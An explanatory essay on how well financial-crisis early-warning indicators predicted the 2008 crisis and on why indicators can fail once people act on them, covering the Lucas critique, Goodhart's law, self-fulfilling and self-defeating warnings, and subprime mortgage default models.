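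Bussière applied the model, without re-estimating it, to 19 mostly emerging economies. The correlation between forecast and outcome was about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect fit and 0 no relation. The correlation between the countries' forecast and actual rankings was 0.42. Bussière called these results very encouraging for a ten-year-old equation with three variables. He also found that the countries under most pressure in 2008 were not those that had suffered most in 1994, 1997 or 1998, so a list of the countries hit hardest in the past would have predicted the pressure less well than the model did.

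The result depends heavily on Venezuela, which had the lowest outcome and nearly the lowest forecast. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.59 to 0.40. Russia came under more pressure than any country except Poland, but the model ranked it 16th of 19. Of the five countries under the most pressure, only Brazil and Poland were among the five with the highest forecasts. The forecasts were also far too low overall, averaging about −2 when the average outcome was about 14. Bussière suggested that contagion from other countries might explain the gap.

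Nine countries appear both in Bussière's test and in Rose and Spiegel's list of the countries that suffered most. The table ranks these nine by each measure, with 1 as the worst.

| Country | Rose and Spiegel's severity score | Bussière's currency pressure | Forecast of the 1999 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| South Korea | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hungary | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| South Africa | 4 | 7 | 4 |
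| Turkey | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Russia | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Mexico | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Thailand | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Poland | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The two measures of damage rank these nine countries in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of about −0.3. Poland's currency fell sharply, but its economy grew by 4.8% in 2008 and its credit rating barely changed. Argentina's currency fell much less, but its share market lost half its value and its credit rating dropped steeply. Judged by Rose and Spiegel's score, the 1999 model would have done no better than guesswork on these countries. Nine countries are too few to show which measure is better, but forecasters need to say what kind of damage they are warning about.

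Even a careful composite can give odd results. Rose and Spiegel's score puts Japan among the less affected countries, although its economy shrank severely in late 2008 and early 2009. The score counts a rising currency as a sign of health, and the yen rose during the crisis as investors unwound bets they had financed by borrowing cheaply in Japan. Rose and Spiegel kept Japan in the data and took the result as a reason for caution.

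### Which months to count

Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, thought Rose and Spiegel had measured the wrong months. The crisis became severe around the world only in September 2008 and continued into 2009, so figures for 2008 mix the end of the boom with the start of the bust. Lithuania's economy, for example, grew by 3.7% in 2008 according to the data Rose and Spiegel used. Frankel and Saravelos measured GDP from the second quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2009, and found some of the largest falls in the Baltic countries.

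Timing matters especially for indicators such as a strong currency or rising share prices. If prices are still rising in the first months of the period being measured, the country looks healthier just when the indicator signals the most risk. Frankel and Saravelos therefore measured changes in currencies and share prices from 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers failed, to 9 March 2009, when world share prices reached their lowest point. They also measured damage by industrial production and by whether a country had to borrow from the IMF.

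The indicators came from earlier research, not from a search for the best fit to 2008. In 83 papers on early warning, reserves had been a significant predictor in 50 and the real exchange rate in 48. The next most successful indicator, GDP, had been significant in only 25. These counts favour indicators that economists test often, but reserves and the exchange rate ranked highest in every group of papers.

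Reserves and the real exchange rate also had some success as indicators in 2008–09. Frankel and Saravelos tested five measures of reserves against five measures of damage, and found a significant effect in just over half of the tests after allowing for income. Currencies that had risen the most in real terms before the crisis fell further during it, but overvaluation did not reliably predict other kinds of damage. Fast credit growth went with more damage in all ten tests, but the effect was significant in only three.

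The indicators had modest effects. Frankel and Saravelos combined currency falls and reserve losses into an index of pressure, and reserves and income together explained 4% of its variation among 151 countries. Adding past appreciation and whether the country had a fixed exchange rate raised this to 31%, in a smaller sample of 65. A country would have needed extra reserves equal to about a year's GDP to lower its index by one standard deviation, or slightly more than half the difference between Russia's index and China's.

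They also used reserves and income to predict which countries would borrow from the IMF. With a threshold of a one-in-three predicted probability, the model identified about three in ten of the countries that borrowed and wrongly flagged about two in ten of the others. That is a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.67, slightly worse than the 0.61 that the signals approach achieved in the Asian crisis. No country had a predicted probability above 46%.

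IMF loans also make the damage harder to measure. A loan raises a country's reserves in the middle of its crisis and so makes the country look healthier. In their pressure index, Frankel and Saravelos assumed that any country that received IMF money would otherwise have lost all its reserves. With that assumption, their model underestimated Hungary's crisis, while Bussière's model overestimated it. Bussière used reported reserves, and Hungary borrowed from the IMF in November 2008, so the loan probably hid some of the pressure that his model had predicted. Part of the apparent false alarm may therefore reflect the loan rather than an error in the model.

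The choice of months explains only part of the disagreement. Rose and Spiegel (2010), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, extended their data to 2009 and still found few reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses seemed to suffer less. Frankel and Saravelos replied that annual figures blur the start and end of the crisis, even when they cover two years.

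Other economists were also divided about reserves. Frankel and Saravelos cite a 2009 study in which Berkmen and colleagues measured damage by how far forecasters lowered their growth forecasts. The study found that fast credit growth and heavily indebted financial systems mattered, but found little sign that reserves did. Rose and Spiegel, however, cite Fratzscher's finding that currencies fell by an average of 23% against the dollar in countries with below-average reserves and by 7% in the others. The evidence that reserves mattered is therefore stronger for currencies than for economic growth, as expected, since central banks hold reserves partly to defend their currencies.

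### The country where the crisis began

Frankel and Saravelos studied which countries the crisis hurt. They treated the crisis itself as an external shock and left out house prices and financial deregulation, which were not among the indicators in the earlier literature on international crises. Even a perfect version of their model would have predicted which countries a shock would hurt, but not that American mortgages would cause one.

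The credit gap, the BIS measure of how far credit has risen above its trend, was better suited to identifying the country where the crisis began. Trehan calculated the gap for the United States, using only data up to the year being assessed, and found that it exceeded five percentage points in every year from 2001. In the BIS's original data, the gap had exceeded that threshold within the three years before 74% of crises.

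Under that three-year limit, the signals in 2001, 2002 and 2003 would count as false alarms and only those from 2004 onward as correct, because the crisis began in 2007. The gap had also exceeded five points for three years in the mid-1980s. The economists Adrian and Shin count the events of 1987 as a financial crisis, but Laeven and Valencia's list of banking crises gives a different date for that decade, so whether the earlier warning was correct depends on which dating is used.

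Trehan's other indicator was a rule for housing booms that Bordo and Jeanne had published in 2002. It gives a signal when average price growth over three years, after inflation, goes outside its normal range. Slightly more than half of the housing booms they identified in 15 rich countries had ended in a bust, compared with one in eight share-market booms. The rule signalled a boom from 2003 in an index of prices in 20 American cities and from 2005 in a national index by the same compilers, but it never signalled one in the federal housing regulator's index.

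Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, extended the test to other rich countries and added property prices to the BIS indicator. They found it fairly successful for several banking systems in distress, including that of the United States. One version, with information up to October 2008, covered 18 countries. Their rule gave a warning if the credit gap exceeded six points and either property prices were more than 15% above trend or share prices more than 60% above.

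How well the rule did depends on what counts as a crisis. A strict definition required more than one large bank to fail or need emergency government support. Only the United States, Britain and Belgium qualified, and the rule flagged the United States and Britain up to three years ahead. It missed Belgium because property prices there were 14.45% above trend in 2006, just below the threshold. A looser definition included any country whose government injected capital, bought assets or extended guarantees beyond household deposits. Fourteen countries qualified, and the rule flagged nine. It missed Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and gave false alarms for Denmark and New Zealand.

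Nine of the rule's 11 warnings were correct under this definition, but 14 of the 18 countries had a crisis, so someone who picked 11 of them at random would get at least nine right about half the time. Under the strict definition, nine of the 11 warnings were false alarms. The evidence that the rule could tell endangered rich countries from safe ones in 2008 is therefore weak. Its best result was a signal for the United States well before the crisis, when the logit model described earlier put the risk there at about 1%.

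The mistakes show that a boom at home is a poor guide to which countries will suffer. Denmark and New Zealand had large credit and property booms, but neither had met even the looser definition of a banking crisis by October 2008, although one Danish institution had failed. New Zealand still ranks eighth on Rose and Spiegel's list, mainly because its currency fell and its economy shrank. Germany and Switzerland had shown no dangerous boom at home, but their banks lost money on foreign assets. Germany and Japan both suffered, although their house prices had been flat or falling for years. Japan's banks held up, but its output and industrial production fell heavily.

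Rose and Spiegel argued that if economists cannot explain which countries suffered in a crisis whose date they know, they have little hope of building a system that must also predict the date. This is a good objection to a system that ranks countries by how badly a global crisis will hurt them, but it is less convincing against one that looks for the place where a crisis will begin. A reliable warning about American credit in 2005 would have been valuable to Germany and Switzerland even if nobody could say how much each would lose.

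### What was known before the crisis?

All of these economists used data from before the crisis, but they chose some parts of their tests after it. Anyone who knows how a crisis turned out can find an indicator that would have predicted it, even using only data from before the crisis. The table shows which parts of each study date from before the crisis and which parts its authors chose later.

| Study | Fixed before the crisis | Chosen afterwards |
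|---|---|---|
| Rose and Spiegel | No set of indicators; the data end in 2006 | Possible causes, measures of damage, period |
| Frankel and Saravelos | Most of the research behind their indicators | Exact versions of the indicators, measures of damage, period |
| Bussière | The three variables and their weights | Which version of the 1999 model to use, the four months |
| Trehan | Both indicators and the range for house prices | Which indicators to test |
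| Borio and Drehmann | The credit gap and the general method | Property prices, new thresholds from data up to 2003 |

Rose and Spiegel had the most freedom to use hindsight, since they chose many of their variables from explanations of the 2008 crisis that other economists had already offered. That should have helped them find a pattern, but they found almost none.

The same freedom is a reason to doubt the studies with positive results. Bussière had the least freedom, because the weights in the equation had been published in 1999. Frankel and Saravelos were also fairly strict. Three of the 83 papers they drew on were studies of the 2008 crisis itself, too few to affect the lead that reserves and the exchange rate had over other indicators. They also rejected an indicator that an economist choosing only by fit to 2008 would have kept. Countries that had grown fast before the crisis suffered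 larger falls in output, but in earlier crises slow growth had been the danger sign.

Trehan did not adjust the two indicators but picked them from a large number, and acknowledged that some of the others would have failed. Suppose economists had published 20 indicators, and each had a 20% chance of giving a signal for the United States in 2005 whether or not a crisis was coming. If the indicators were independent, the chance of at least two giving a signal would be 93%. A researcher could then find two successful indicators after almost any crisis. This objection is weaker for the credit gap, because in 2002 the BIS economists had already called it the best predictor of banking crises they had tested. They had also said they wanted to include property prices, so adding them in 2009 was not purely hindsight.

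The choice of threshold is harder to defend. Borio and Drehmann tried three thresholds for property prices on data up to 2003, then tested all three on the new crises. The table shows the results for warnings up to three years ahead, using the looser definition of a crisis for the later period.

| Property prices above trend | Crises caught up to 2003 | Noise-to-signal ratio up to 2003 | Crises caught afterwards | Noise-to-signal ratio afterwards |
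|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 69% | 0.11 | 64% | 0.52 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.07 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 25% | 62% | 0.06 | 7% | 2.33 |

An analyst using the signals approach in 2003 would have chosen the 25% threshold because it had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. After that, it caught only one of 14 crises and gave signals more than twice as often in calm periods as before crises. The 15% threshold did best after 2003, but it had the highest noise-to-signal ratio of the three in the earlier data. A central bank with the right indicator in 2003 could therefore still have missed nearly every crisis that followed, because the past data favoured the wrong threshold.

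## Why might an indicator stop working once people act on it?

Even if a central bank had picked the right indicator and threshold in 2003, the threshold would have come from decades in which nobody had acted on the indicator. If the bank had started to restrain lending whenever the credit gap passed six points, lenders and borrowers would have had a reason to behave differently, and the old relation between the gap and crises might have changed.

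An indicator can stop working in four ways once people act on it. People may change their behaviour because policy has changed, or they may manipulate an indicator that has become a target. A warning may also lead to action that prevents the crisis, or it may frighten investors and cause the crisis. The right response depends on the cause. If banks have learned to manipulate a model's data, the model needs different data, but replacing it would be a mistake if it looks inaccurate only because governments keep acting on its warnings and preventing crises.

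### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, a point now known as the Lucas critique. He reasoned that the equations in a model of the economy summarise people's decisions, and that people base those decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so their behaviour changes when policy changes.

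Lucas's best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. When inflation was high, output had tended to be high and unemployment low, so the large economic models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas explained the same data differently. A producer sees the price of its own product straight away but learns about the general price level only later. If its price rises by 5%, demand for the product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more. But all prices may have risen by 5%, which is no reason to do anything. The producer has to guess, and usually attributes part of the rise to each cause. Across the whole economy,

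output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly producers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others, and θ is the share of a surprise that they attribute to their own market. Lucas derived θ from two variances:

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

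Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has varied around 2%, so people expect 2%. In years with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and an economist who plots the data will find a stable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4% and output returns to trend. If the new policy also makes prices more erratic, surprise inflation has less effect on output. With τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, producers attribute 80% of a surprise to their own market, but only 25% if σ² rises to 12.

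The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment by assuming that firms would regard it as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit known to come and go, lasting one year on average with gaps of five, could have about 4.5 times that effect, because firms would hurry to invest while it lasted. (He thought that realistic delays would lower the figure somewhat.)

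Early warning models have the same weakness, because their thresholds are also based on decisions that people made under past policies. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that when British companies with agreed overdrafts expected tighter limits on bank lending in the 1960s, they borrowed sooner in case the banks withdrew the overdrafts. A jump in lending could therefore reflect fear of a restriction rather than a boom.

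Lucas argued that forecasters can still keep short-term forecasts accurate by adjusting their equations as new data arrive, although this accuracy is no evidence about what a different policy would do. He also argued that people's responses are easier to predict when policy follows rules that they know and understand. Economists will struggle to estimate how banks respond if a central bank raises capital requirements whenever it sees fit, but if it follows a published rule for long enough, they can estimate a new relation that takes the rule into account.

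### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers. He later called it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a blog about central banking.

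In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen.

Some of this would probably have happened without any targets. A central bank that picks whichever of several measures best fit past data is choosing partly on luck, so the fit will usually get worse afterwards. The 25% threshold for property prices described earlier had the best record up to 2003 and the worst record after it, although nobody had used it for control.

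Britain's experience also fits the Lucas critique better than it fits the idea of people manipulating a target. Until 1971 a cartel of large banks kept the gap between interest rates on loans and deposits constant, so the Bank of England's equations for the money supply left it out. A reform that year ended the cartel, and banks competed by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap. At times a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it. Over six months in 1973, M3, a broad measure of money, grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, much faster than officials had forecast. Goodhart considers much of this growth artificial. A narrower measure, M1, stayed close to what the old equations predicted.

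Goodhart's law goes further than the Lucas critique in one respect. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by the firms they regulate. Strathern's popular 1997 version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is stronger than Goodhart's wording, which describes only a tendency.

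*The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) applied the law to the models that banks use to measure risk. Regulators required banks to calculate value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Because the measure depends on a single point in the range of possible losses, a bank can lower it without becoming safer. For example, if a bank sells insurance against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening on any given day, the possible loss could ruin the bank without affecting the figure it reports.

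Banks can also make the models fail without manipulating anything. A forecast of financial risk, unlike the weather forecasts Daníelsson compares it to, can change what it predicts if many banks respond to it in the same way. When Russia's crisis hit in 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which pushed many banks over their risk limits. They sold similar assets at the same time, so prices fell further and buyers became harder to find. In the crash of 1987, investors using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as share prices fall, also all tried to sell at once.

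Daníelsson concluded that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it, but his two cases support only the narrower claim that trouble arises when many investors use the same method. He acknowledges that regulation played no direct role in the 1987 crash. Regulation can make this kind of failure more likely by requiring banks to use similar models.

Governments could manipulate the indicators in an early warning system too. In 1997 Thailand and South Korea had less foreign currency available to spend than they reported in their published reserves. If investors and the IMF judged a country's safety mainly by its reserves, its government would have an even stronger reason to make the figure look good.

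### Warnings that prevent the crisis

A warning is self-defeating if it prompts governments to take action that prevents the predicted crisis. The warning then turns out to be wrong, so nobody can both correctly predict a crisis and avoid it. Bussière calls this an "impossibility theorem", although it is an informal argument rather than a mathematical proof.

Suppose a country has a 40% risk of a crisis when its indicator is above the threshold and nobody acts. The authorities act on three out of four warnings, and acting cuts the risk by 80%, to 8%. The table shows what happens after 100 warnings.

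| Response | Warnings | Risk of a crisis | Crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities act | 75 | 8% | 6 |
| Authorities do nothing | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 16% | 16 |

Crises follow only 16 of the 100 warnings. Under the usual rules, the other 84 count as false alarms, even though action prevented a crisis after 24 of them. Someone who knows only the 16% rate cannot tell this model from a much weaker one that identifies countries with a 16% risk and whose warnings nobody acts on.

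If the authorities act on enough warnings, a good indicator can seem to point the wrong way. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 5% in countries without a warning. If nobody acts, the risk after a warning is 40%, or eight times as high. With the response in the table, it is about three times as high. If the authorities acted on every warning and removed 90% of the risk, only 4% of warnings would come before a crisis, so crises would be less common after a warning than without one.

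The greatest danger comes when someone judges the model by this record. A finance ministry may start ignoring its warnings, or an economist who re-estimates the model may drop the indicator. If the authorities then stop acting, the risk returns to 40%.

A fairer test would be to record what the authorities did after each warning and compare the 25 cases without action with the 75 others. This works well only if the two groups started with similar risks. If authorities act mainly on the most alarming warnings, the countries they leave alone were safer to begin with, and the action will look less effective than it was.

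Someone with a bad model could describe every false alarm as a crisis averted, so the claim needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning. About 80% of the warnings from the IMF's models were false alarms, meaning that a crisis followed only 20% of them. If the risk without action was 40%, governments would have had to act on five of every eight warnings and remove 80% of the risk each time to bring it down to 20%. That seems unlikely, since the models were only one of six parts of the IMF's assessment. Nor can a missed crisis be excused this way. The logit model that put the American risk at about 1% in 2007 gave no warning for anyone to act on.

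### Warnings that cause the crisis

A self-fulfilling warning prompts action that brings about the predicted event. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), illustrates this with a financially sound bank in 1932. A rumour that the bank is insolvent leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. In Merton's definition, the belief is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. He added that the person who made the prophecy will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

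The usual tests of an early warning system can misjudge it if its warnings change the risk of a crisis. Suppose a model picks countries at random, and each has a 5% risk of a crisis, but publishing a warning raises the risk to 30%. Then 30% of the model's warnings come true, even though it chose the countries at random. A self-fulfilling warning therefore makes a model look better than it is, while one that helps prevent a crisis makes it look worse.

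A warning can have this effect only if a crisis depends on what people expect. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1996) gives a simple example with two traders. Each has enough domestic money to buy 6 units of the central bank's reserves, and selling the currency costs a trader 1. If the reserves run out, the government devalues, and foreign money becomes worth 50% more in domestic money. The table shows what the traders gain or lose.

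| Reserves | If one trader sells | If both sell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The seller loses 1 | Each loses 1 | No attack |
| 10 | The seller loses 1 | Each gains 1.5 | Attack only if each expects the other to sell |
| 6 | The seller gains 2 | Each gains 0.5 | Attack |

With reserves of 10, a public warning might determine whether the currency survives, because it gives each trader a reason to expect the other to sell. A warning would change nothing if reserves were 20 or 6.

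Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), showed that this result depends on an unrealistic assumption. In Obstfeld's example, both traders know the reserves exactly, and each knows that the other does. If each trader instead has slightly inaccurate private information about the economy, only one outcome is possible for each state of the economy.

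A simplified version shows why. Let *s* be the share of speculators who must attack to break the peg, so a stronger currency has a higher *s*. Attacking costs *t*, and an attacker receives *G* if the peg breaks. Consider the speculator whose information makes attacking and waiting equally attractive. This person has no idea whether most others have seen better or worse news, so every share of attackers from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that the share exceeds *s* is 1 − *s*, and the two choices are equally attractive when

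(1 − *s*)*G* = *t*, or *s* = 1 − *t*/*G*

If *G* is 5 and the cost of trading, *t*, is 1, every peg with a strength below 0.8 breaks and every stronger one survives. If *t* rises to 2, the dividing line falls to 0.6. The dividing line therefore depends on the cost of trading as well as on the economy. Morris and Shin found that it also depends on how much hot money (money that investors can move quickly) is in circulation. An indicator's best threshold could change for these reasons even if governments and their policies stayed the same.

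*Speculative attacks* extended the result to a wider range of assumptions about the speculators' information. It also allowed for sunspots, random events that have no economic meaning but might influence what people expect others to do.

This makes self-fulfilling warnings seem less likely, but a published warning weakens the assumption behind the result. Everyone sees the warning and knows that the others have seen it, whereas private information gives each speculator a slightly different picture. *Public Information, Private Information, and the Multiplicity of Equilibria in Coordination Games* (Hellwig, 2002) showed that several outcomes become possible again if public information is precise enough compared with private information.

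Bussière suggests how economists could tell which effect dominates. If warnings are mostly self-defeating, crises should become rarer, indicators such as reserves should improve, and the remaining crises should have causes the models leave out. If warnings are mostly self-fulfilling, the models' record should improve. Governments did build up reserves in the 2000s. Bussière considers this suggestive of the self-defeating effect, but he did not test the idea, and governments may have had other reasons for building reserves.

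### Soros and reflexivity

Reflexivity is the two-way influence between what people believe about a system and how the system behaves. The investor George Soros made it the centre of his theory of markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). People try both to understand a market and to profit from it, and their attempts to profit change the market. Self-defeating and self-fulfilling warnings are both examples of reflexivity. The response to a self-defeating warning makes the predicted event less likely, and the response to a self-fulfilling one makes it more likely.

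In one of Soros's examples, banks in the 1970s used ratios such as debt to exports to judge whether developing countries could repay their loans. But the banks' own lending helped those economies grow, which improved the ratios and encouraged more lending. When the lending slowed, the ratios quickly got worse. An early warning indicator can therefore look healthiest while the danger is growing.

Critics of Soros's theory object that its basic idea was not new, since Merton and Keynes had already described how expectations affect events. They also say the theory does not specify when a boom will turn into a bust, so almost any market history fits it. Soros accepts that it gives no exact predictions but argues that social science cannot provide them. For someone designing an early warning system, the critics are more convincing. The theory behind the credit gap includes a similar loop between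 borrowing and asset prices, but it also gives a quantity to measure and a threshold to test.

### Can a published forecast still come true?

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a forecast can be correct even though people react to it. The forecaster must know how they will react, and the outcome must change without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. The forecaster can then look for a number that will still be right after people respond to it.

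Suppose the risk of a crisis is 40% if nobody acts, and the authorities do more when the published forecast *p* is higher. The actual risk might then be

*r*(*p*) = 0.40 × (1 − *p*)

A forecast of 40% would be wrong, because the response to it would lower the risk to 24%. A forecast of 24% would also be wrong, because the weaker response would leave the risk at about 30%. But a forecast of 28.6% would be correct, because the response would leave the risk at 28.6%. Such a forecast always exists when the forecast and the risk both lie between 0 and 1 and the response has no jumps.

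Early warning systems often have a jump because they use thresholds. Suppose the risk of a crisis is 40% if the authorities do nothing and 8% if they act decisively, and they act only when the published risk is 25% or more. No published number can be right, because any number below 25% would be too low and any other would be too high. Bussière's theorem therefore holds exactly in this case. A gradual response would remove the problem, as would a known habit of acting on only some warnings. If the authorities always acted on three in four, as in the earlier example, a published probability of 16% would be correct.

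Market prices can also become less informative when people act on them. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) studies supervisors and others who use prices to decide whether to intervene in a firm. Suppose one bank is worth 50 without help and 70 with it, and another is worth 70 without help. If investors expect the supervisor to help the weak bank, both banks trade at 70, and the price no longer shows which one needs help. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* explains the calm markets before the Asian crisis in a similar way, saying that investors may have expected a rescue.

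The three economists found that prices remain useful if the supervisor has good enough information of its own. For example, a supervisor that can estimate each bank's unaided value to within 5 can tell 50 from 70, and can then use the price to refine its estimate. A central bank that relies on market prices therefore still needs to examine banks directly.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a general form of the problem in machine learning. A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. For instance, if a bank predicts that a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default. The paper studies what happens when someone keeps retraining a model on data that its own predictions helped produce.

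In the smooth example above, a forecaster who starts at 40% and always publishes the latest observed risk would publish 24%, then 30.4%, 27.8% and 28.9%, gradually approaching 28.6%. With the jump at 25%, the forecasts would alternate between 40% and 8% forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. In this simple case, the actual risk must change by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the forecast, and in the smooth example it changes by 0.4 points.

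Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a warning system by, because a less accurate forecast can reduce the risk more. If the forecaster in the smooth example published 60%, the risk would fall to 16%, compared with 28.6% after an honest forecast. But the published forecast would be wrong by 44 points, and the authorities would probably stop believing such forecasts once they noticed.

### Warnings that people ignore, and forecasts with conditions

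Bussière's first reply to the impossibility theorem is that people often ignore warnings. Few currency crises followed those in Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, and many institutions moved their researchers to other work. Even a government that believes a warning may not act on it. Raising interest rates or reforming banks is expensive and unpopular now, while the benefit comes later and is invisible if the policy works. Elections and weak parliamentary majorities delay action further. Bussière and Mulder found in 2000 that adding such political variables improved an early warning model.

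Investors may not respond much either. Garber said at the IMF forum in 2001 that Deutsche Bank's clients made big trades because of a convincing story, not a model. Kristin Forbes, then an economist at the US Treasury, compared the forecasts of three investment-bank models for 16 countries from January to October 2001. All three put the same country among their four most vulnerable in only four of the ten months. Investors can hardly use such warnings to coordinate an attack if the models disagree about which country is vulnerable.

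However, these observations come from a time when the models had little influence, so they don't show what would happen if everyone trusted one. Bussière also concedes that ignored warnings don't disprove the theorem, because a prediction that nobody acts on may come true, but it doesn't prevent the crisis.

His second reply is to make the forecast conditional, so that it predicts a crisis only if the government does not take a particular step. The forecast can then be right even though no crisis occurs. In the earlier example, the forecaster would publish two numbers, a 40% risk without action and an 8% risk with it. A single probability of 16% mixes the two and gives a government little help in deciding whether to act.

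Conditional forecasts are harder to test, because each country either acts or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The forecaster therefore needs to define the action in advance, with a condition that others can check, such as "unless reserves cover all short-term debt by December". A vague condition like "unless the government does enough" could be used to explain away any result. Others can then compare the 40% with the crisis rate among countries that did not act, and the 8% with the rate among those that did, although, as noted earlier, the two groups may differ in other ways.

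### Publishing warnings or keeping them secret

A secret warning cannot start a panic, but Bussière points out that it may leak, or another analyst may build a similar model and publish the results. Building one is not difficult, because the models mostly use public data. Secrecy also makes a warning easier to ignore, since voters and parliaments cannot ask a government why it did nothing.

When the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch for threats to its financial system, officials planned to decide case by case whether to publish a warning. This lets the board weigh the risk of causing a panic, but it makes publication itself alarming, because investors will assume that the board would not have taken that risk unless the danger was serious.

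Bussière leans towards publishing results frequently. Investors would then respond to small changes as they happened, and no single release would be a great shock. Some of Garber's clients wanted Deutsche Bank's probabilities in order to learn what a large bank was telling its other clients. Regular releases would not remove this interest, but each one would contain less news. Starting in a calm period would be safest, because the first release could cause a panic in an already vulnerable country.

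The case for publishing a warning is much stronger for slow-growing weaknesses than for a bank or country about to run out of cash. If a central bank warns of a credit boom and lenders become more cautious, the warning has worked, and there may be years left to act. If it warns that a country cannot repay its short-term foreign debt, lenders may refuse to renew their loans and so bring on the crisis.

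Governments can also make it safer to publish warnings by protecting people from the consequences of a panic. Merton observed that bank runs in the United States had become rare after the government introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s. Depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to withdraw it because of a warning.

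## Have indicators been seen to fail because people responded to them?

Economists have several times measured indicators failing because people responded to them, mainly in mortgage lending and bank regulation. National crises are too rare to study this way, but lenders make millions of loans, and researchers can see which ones default. Indicators can also become less reliable for other reasons, so the best studies compare cases where people had an incentive to respond with similar cases where they had none.

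### Lenders who sold their mortgages

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure and whether an appraiser has overvalued the house. Investors who buy mortgages cannot verify such details. They see the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value), and they pay the same price whether or not the lender has checked anything else.

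Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, and 20 of them would default. A lender that interviews them turns away 15 of the 20, so only 5 of its 85 loans go bad, or about 6%. A lender that looks only at the score lends to all 100, and 20% default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict a default rate of about 6% for the second lender.

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) found evidence that lenders increasingly set interest rates on American subprime mortgages by the numbers investors could see. (This is Uday Rajan, not Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's former chief economist.) From 1997 to 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold through securitisation rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios rose from about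 3% to almost 50%.

The three economists then fitted a logit model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders kept most of their loans, and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

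Several comparisons suggest that lenders' behaviour was part of the cause. A model fitted to the earliest loans with little documentation of income predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000 correctly on average, so the method worked while lenders' incentives stayed the same. From 2003 onward, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation, where a lender's own checks matter most, and for borrowers with low credit scores.

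Falling house prices cannot explain the errors for loans issued up to 2004, because prices two years later were still higher than when the loans were issued. They explain part of the error for loans issued in 2005 and 2006. The table shows how far actual defaults exceeded predictions, in percentage points. The predictions in the last column use the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster had.

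| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted with later loans | Refitted, with actual house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

For the 2006 loans, the original error was 25.5 points. Refitting the model on newer loans removed 10.4 points and accounting for house prices removed another 9, which left 6.1. Some of the 10.4 points probably also came from lenders' behaviour, since the newer loans already reflected it. If nothing else contributed to the remaining 6.1 points, the change in lending might explain between a quarter and two-thirds of the error.

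Rajan and colleagues also tested two other explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that selling loans gave lenders cheaper money, which might have led them to accept riskier borrowers knowingly. Lenders should then have charged those borrowers more, making interest rates vary more among people with the same credit score, but those rates became more alike. The second was that borrowers might have inflated their credit scores before applying. Scores should then have dropped soon after the loan, especially among people with low scores, but drops were more common among people with high ones.

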